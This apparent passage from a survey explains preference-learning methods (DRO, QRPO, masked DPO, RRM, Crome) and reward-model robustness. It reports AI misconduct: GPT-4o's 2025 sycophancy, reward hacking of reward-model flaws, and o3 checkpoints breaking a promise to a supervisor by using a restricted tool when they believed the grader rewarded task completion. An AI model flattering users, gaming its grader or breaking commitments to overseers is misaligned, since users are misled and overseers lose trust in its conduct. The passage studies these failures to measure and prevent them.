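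OpenAI ran into the last of these problems in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

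OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began reversing it three days later.

This episode doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs-up data, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI still considers the clicks a useful signal, and it was using reinforcement learning with several rewards, not DRO. Still, the episode is a warning for anyone who wants to run DRO on user clicks alone. V(x) corrects for some prompts attracting higher ratings than others, but if users rate a flattering answer above an honest one to the same prompt, the difference remains after subtracting V. The KL penalty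 doesn't make honest answers score higher either. DRO has only the ratings, without the other reward signal that OpenAI had to balance the clicks.

### Doing without the value network

Later researchers kept DRO's goal of learning from single ratings but tried to avoid training a second network. In *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025) normalize rewards using the spread of rewards for each prompt. They report better results than SFT, KTO and DRO.

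Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, change the reward so that Z can be worked out exactly. Their method, QRPO, replaces a response's reward with the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. A response that beats 90% of them gets 0.9, whatever its original score. For responses from the reference policy, these new rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, which gives

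Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

At β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77 for every prompt. QRPO therefore makes a response more likely if it beats more than 77% of the reference policy's responses, and less likely otherwise. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that estimating Z from the original rewards at that β would take about 10^40 samples if those rewards followed a normal distribution.

On LeetCode programming problems, programs written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model passed an average of 32.7% of the checks after training with QRPO, 30.2% after training with DPO and 20.9% before training. The researchers didn't compare QRPO with DRO, which had no public implementation and which they considered less simple and stable because it trains two networks together.

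QRPO needs a reward model or a program that can score the reference policy's responses, so a log of users' clicks would not be enough. KTO needs neither and is still in use. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on KTO's loss to train models that write code. Joshi also co-wrote *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (2025), whose method can learn from unpaired good examples, bad examples or a mixture.

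### Math agents and checked answers

In mathematics, a program can often replace the human rater by comparing the final answer with the correct one. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) used such checks in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* to train models that solve problems with the help of Python. The model reasons about a problem and writes code, a Python interpreter runs it, and the model continues from the output, with up to six turns to give an answer.

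For each problem, the researchers collected 30 complete attempts and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They randomly paired one correct attempt with one incorrect attempt. The model sometimes ignored a bug in its code and gave a correct answer it had memorized, so the researchers removed correct attempts in which the last run of the code had failed. Other faulty reasoning could still get through, and the check couldn't distinguish good correct solutions from poor ones.

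They trained on these pairs with a version of DPO that adds up the log-ratios over all the turns but masks, or leaves out, the interpreter's output. The model didn't write that output, so training on it would teach the model to predict error messages instead of solving problems.

Masking gives the exact loss only because the same code always produces the same output. If a person supplied the replies, an attempt could succeed partly through luck, so the loss would need an extra term to correct for that. Xiong and colleagues suggest estimating this term with a value network, much as DRO does.

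They repeated the procedure for three rounds, with new attempts each time. Two-thirds of the attempts came from the latest model and the rest from the previous one, for variety. They also updated the reference policy after each round, which let the model move further from where it started. The table shows the percentage of problems that Gemma-1.1-7B solved on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on the harder MATH.

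| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| Further SFT on correct attempts only | 79.2% | 47.3% |
| Repeated DPO without masking | 81.7% | 48.9% |
| Masked DPO, one round | 81.5% | 49.1% |
| Masked DPO, three rounds | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| Masked DPO, three rounds, fixed reference policy | 79.9% | 48.0% |

These models and scores are now out of date, but the comparisons are still informative. Learning from incorrect attempts helped more than imitating correct ones, as it had in SLiC-HF. Keeping the reference policy fixed lowered scores more than leaving out the masking did. Moving far from the SFT model is less risky here than with a learned reward model, because the check on the final answer is harder to exploit.

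The training made the model more reliable without clearly extending what it could solve. When Xiong and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, its advantage over SFT disappeared beyond about 16 attempts. They concluded that preference learning drew out knowledge the model already had.

Developers now usually train on checkable answers with online reinforcement learning, without first turning the results into pairs. Matrenok and colleagues name PPO and GRPO as the standard algorithms. GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, so it needs neither pairs nor a value network. If every attempt at a problem gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

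## Does RRM stop models from exploiting flaws in the reward model?

Most requests have no final answer that a program can check, so training relies on a learned reward model and picks up its mistakes. RSO's β limits how closely the sampler follows the reward model's scores but doesn't correct them, and models trained with SLiC's hinge loss still showed signs of reward hacking. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the reward model itself in *RRM*. Their robust reward model (RRM) is less influenced by features such as length and stock phrases, but the method can't remove flaws that depend on what the user asked.

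Suppose the preferred response is the longer one in 80% of the training pairs. A reward model can then reach 80% accuracy by counting words, without using the prompt. A policy trained on that reward model would mainly learn to write longer responses. In the 700,000 pairs that Liu and colleagues used, about 60% of the preferred responses were longer. Length is the best-known artifact, but bold type, emojis and set phrases can have the same effect.

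### Separating quality from artifacts

Liu and colleagues draw a causal diagram with two possible routes from a pair of responses to its preference label, C. The first runs through S, which measures how much better one response meets the request than the other. S depends on the prompt and both responses. The second runs through A, the difference in artifacts, which depends on the responses alone. They want a reward model in which only S affects the label.

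The RRM paper's Proposition 3.1 states that ordinary preference data can't always show whether A affects the label. The proof uses an extreme case in which S and A are equal in every pair, so σ(S), σ(A) and σ(0.5S + 0.5A) all predict the labels equally well. In real data, S and A are less strongly correlated, so some pairs do help to separate them. But both responses in an ordinary pair answer the same prompt, so a reward model can predict the labels well while largely ignoring the prompt.

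Human raters may also really prefer longer answers. In that case length does affect their labels, and a reward model that ignores it does not capture their judgement.

### Borrowing responses from other prompts

RRM changes the training data and leaves the reward model's design alone. Take three prompts that ask how to boil an egg, what the capital of Peru is, and for a poem about rain. Each comes with a preferred and a rejected response. RRM keeps the egg prompt and pairs up all six responses under it, which gives 15 pairs:

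- The original pair keeps its label.
- In eight pairs, one response is about eggs and the other isn't. The egg response wins, even if it was the one that raters rejected.
- In six pairs, neither response is about eggs. These are ties, so the reward model should give each response a 50% chance of winning.

A long poem and a short answer about Peru now count as a tie, so a reward model that scores longer responses higher gets this pair wrong. In the eight new pairs with a winner, the responses that raters originally preferred win as often as they lose, so the longer response should win only about half the time. If picking the longer response were right for 80% of the original pairs, it would be right for only about 53% of the original and new pairs with a winner combined.

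Many of the 14 extra pairs are too easy to be useful, since a poem is obviously a bad answer to a question about eggs. Liu and colleagues therefore first trained an ordinary reward model and ran it on a random half of the extra pairs. They kept the pairs where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Adding these to the original pairs gave 2.4 million training pairs.

### What RRM improved

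The researchers trained an ordinary reward model and RRM from Gemma-2-9b-it, a small open model from Google that newer models have since outperformed. They tested both on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. RRM raised average accuracy from 80.61% to 84.15%. The largest gain was on Chat Hard, a set of deliberately tricky pairs, from 51.54% to 65.57%. Some of the wrong answers in that set respond to a related but different prompt, and RRM's extra training pairs teach a model to reject similar answers.

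Accuracy on Reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in maths and code, but that would explain a lack of improvement better than a decline.

They then used each reward model to train a policy with DPO. Gemma-2-9b-it wrote five responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best and worst as the training pair. The comparisons included a version of RRM without the ties, and ODIN, an earlier method that gives the reward model separate outputs for quality and length and uses only the quality output. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of 10, and AlpacaEval-2 measures the win rate against GPT-4, with or without a correction for length.

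| Reward model used for DPO | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval-2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval-2, uncorrected | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.27 | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 8.39 | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 8.31 | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 8.44 | 51.73% | 43.24% | 1,722 |

RRM's 19-point gain in the length-controlled win rate comes largely from shorter responses, as the uncorrected rate rose by only about two points. Still, its responses were 29% shorter and won slightly more often, so losing the extra text didn't hurt them with the judge. ODIN, which targets only length, did slightly better on MT-Bench but worse on AlpacaEval-2. The ties made little difference, as leaving them out lowered the AlpacaEval-2 score by less than a point and gave the best MT-Bench score in the table.

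To test an artifact other than length, Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses in the training data and retrained both reward models. They then added the phrase at random to between 5% and 50% of a new set of responses and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64. RRM picked responses with the phrase less often. This is good evidence that the method works on artifacts that weren't specified in advance, though it should work best on artifacts like this phrase, which means the same after any prompt.

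### Where the argument fails

Proposition 3.2 is the much stronger claim that training on the original and extra pairs removes any effect of A on the label. It assumes that labels depend only on S and A, that A never depends on the prompt, and that variables connected in the diagram are not independent in the data by coincidence. The new labels also rely on the assumptions that a rejected response is still acceptable and that two off-topic responses are equally bad.

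Even if all this holds, a reward model could follow a rule that defeats the method:

- If only one response is on topic, choose it.
- If neither is on topic, call it a tie.
- If both are on topic, choose the longer one.

This rule fits every extra label perfectly and still gets 80% of the original pairs right by counting words. The proof doesn't account for this rule because it wrongly assumes that the extra labels also determine the model's predictions on the original pairs. RRM helps only if the network learns a general preference for longer responses, which the extra pairs can then reduce. The experiments suggest that this often happens, but the proposition doesn't guarantee it.

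Flattery is harder to remove because it depends on the prompt. Suppose a user calls their own business plan brilliant and the response agrees. Under the egg prompt, that response is off topic, so the extra pairs contain no information about whether agreeing was right. Only the original pair does, and if raters preferred the flattering answer, RRM keeps their label. So the method would have given little protection against sycophancy like GPT-4o's.

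A confident mistake causes a similar problem. If the rejected egg response gives the wrong boiling time, RRM still labels it the winner over four off-topic responses. In the diagram, anything that depends on both the prompt and the responses belongs to S, so S can include persuasive errors as well as real quality.

The method can also remove preferences that should apply to every prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may label an unsafe response as a winner, or label a safe and an unsafe response as tied. They suggest using a separate safety model to filter the extra pairs, but leave this to future work.

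### How RRM fared in later tests

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), from another Google DeepMind team, makes the most direct comparison. Its method, Crome, uses a language model to rewrite answers so that they are better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy. The reward model then trains on pairs that differ mainly in that respect. Crome also keeps RRM's idea of treating two responses as tied when the question is irrelevant to both. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for pairwise models built on Gemma-2-9B and trained on UltraFeedback.

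| Reward model | Average | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.22% | 63.64% | 77.48% | 85.88% |
| RRM | 82.54% | 71.05% | 74.70% | 87.27% |
| Crome | 87.84% | 72.30% | 87.14% | 94.39% |

Crome's biggest leads over RRM are on Safety and Reasoning, where the content of an on-topic answer matters most. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison with other base models and with reward models that score one response at a time. RRM beat the ordinary model's average in all six set-ups, by 1.3 to 12.5 points, and beat Crome on Chat Hard in three of them. RRM also improved Reasoning in five of the six, which suggests that the drop in the original paper isn't inevitable with this method.

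On reWordBench, which rewords or clutters the text without changing its meaning, the ordinary reward model scored 59.97%, RRM 64.68% and Crome 67.90%. But RRM's advantage over the ordinary model was hard to see when each reward model picked the best of 32 responses. With GPT-4 as the judge, Crome's picks beat RRM's 45% to 22%, with the rest tied, and beat the ordinary model's by the same margin. Higher benchmark accuracy therefore may not produce better responses.

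RRM can only rebalance artifacts that already appear in its dataset, and a policy may find stranger ones during training. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a model to search for them by writing responses that one reward model scored highly and another scored low. This search showed that one leading reward model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to text with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed 79% to 100% of the attacks on these models.

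Bukharin's team added about 1,000 such responses to the training data as rejected responses. They called RRM "quite a strong baseline" for reinforcement learning, but training was much more stable with their own reward model. Their whole process took about three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF. They note that developers could combine the methods, since RRM's borrowed responses take little computing and the adversarial search finds flaws that random borrowing would miss.

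In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the reward model's architecture instead. Their model, CausalRM, splits its internal representation of a response into two parts and uses only one for the score. Training pushes information that predicts the preference out of the other part. They reused RRM's planted phrase but made the test harder by adding it to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones. Accuracy on Anthropic's dialogue data was 59.2% for an ordinary reward model, 66.7% for ODIN and 70.6% for CausalRM. They didn't test RRM. On maths problems, their ordinary reward model favoured shorter answers, so a fixed penalty on length would have made its bias worse.

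Matching responses for length leaves many other flaws. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, built 1,203 pairs of good and flawed responses. In the legal and policy pairs, the flawed version keeps the good one's length and structure but may, for example, leave out a necessary step or tell users what they want to hear. Eight open reward models preferred the good response 67.5% to 84.1% of the time on average. One preferred it only 21.4% of the time when the flawed response lacked necessary caveats. RRM wasn't among the eight, but its argument doesn't cover missing caveats, because whether a caveat is needed depends on the question.

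Developers can also avoid relying on a single reward model. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) trained a policy offline against a family of plausible reward models, aiming for it to do well even under the least favourable one. The method performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data. It protects the policy only if at least one model in the family is reasonably accurate.

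### When the model seeks approval

All these methods try to correct the grader, the process that scores a model's responses. A policy can exploit a grader's flaws without knowing that the grader exists. If long answers keep getting high rewards, for example, training makes long answers more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a different problem called reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, even against the wishes of its users or developers.

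Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI measured reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards completing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that the copies' behavior differs in line with the grader's supposed preference. The researchers used training because a capable model might disbelieve a preference stated in the prompt or recognize a test.

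They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards task completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
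|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version looks more honest than the early one if it believes the grader rewards honesty, and far less honest if it believes the opposite. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, while preferences between other authorities changed less. This is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader influenced these versions, but it doesn't show how a released model would behave after safety training.

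Reward-seeking is plausibly linked to reward hacking, though either can occur without the other. When Redwood Research trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tasks, the model's measured tendency to follow the grader on coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. A better reward model could help by giving a policy fewer chances to earn reward by cheating. But even a perfect reward model would give an honest answer the same score whether the policy was being honest for honesty's sake or for the reward. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend testing for reward-seeking during training by changing what the policy believes about its grader.
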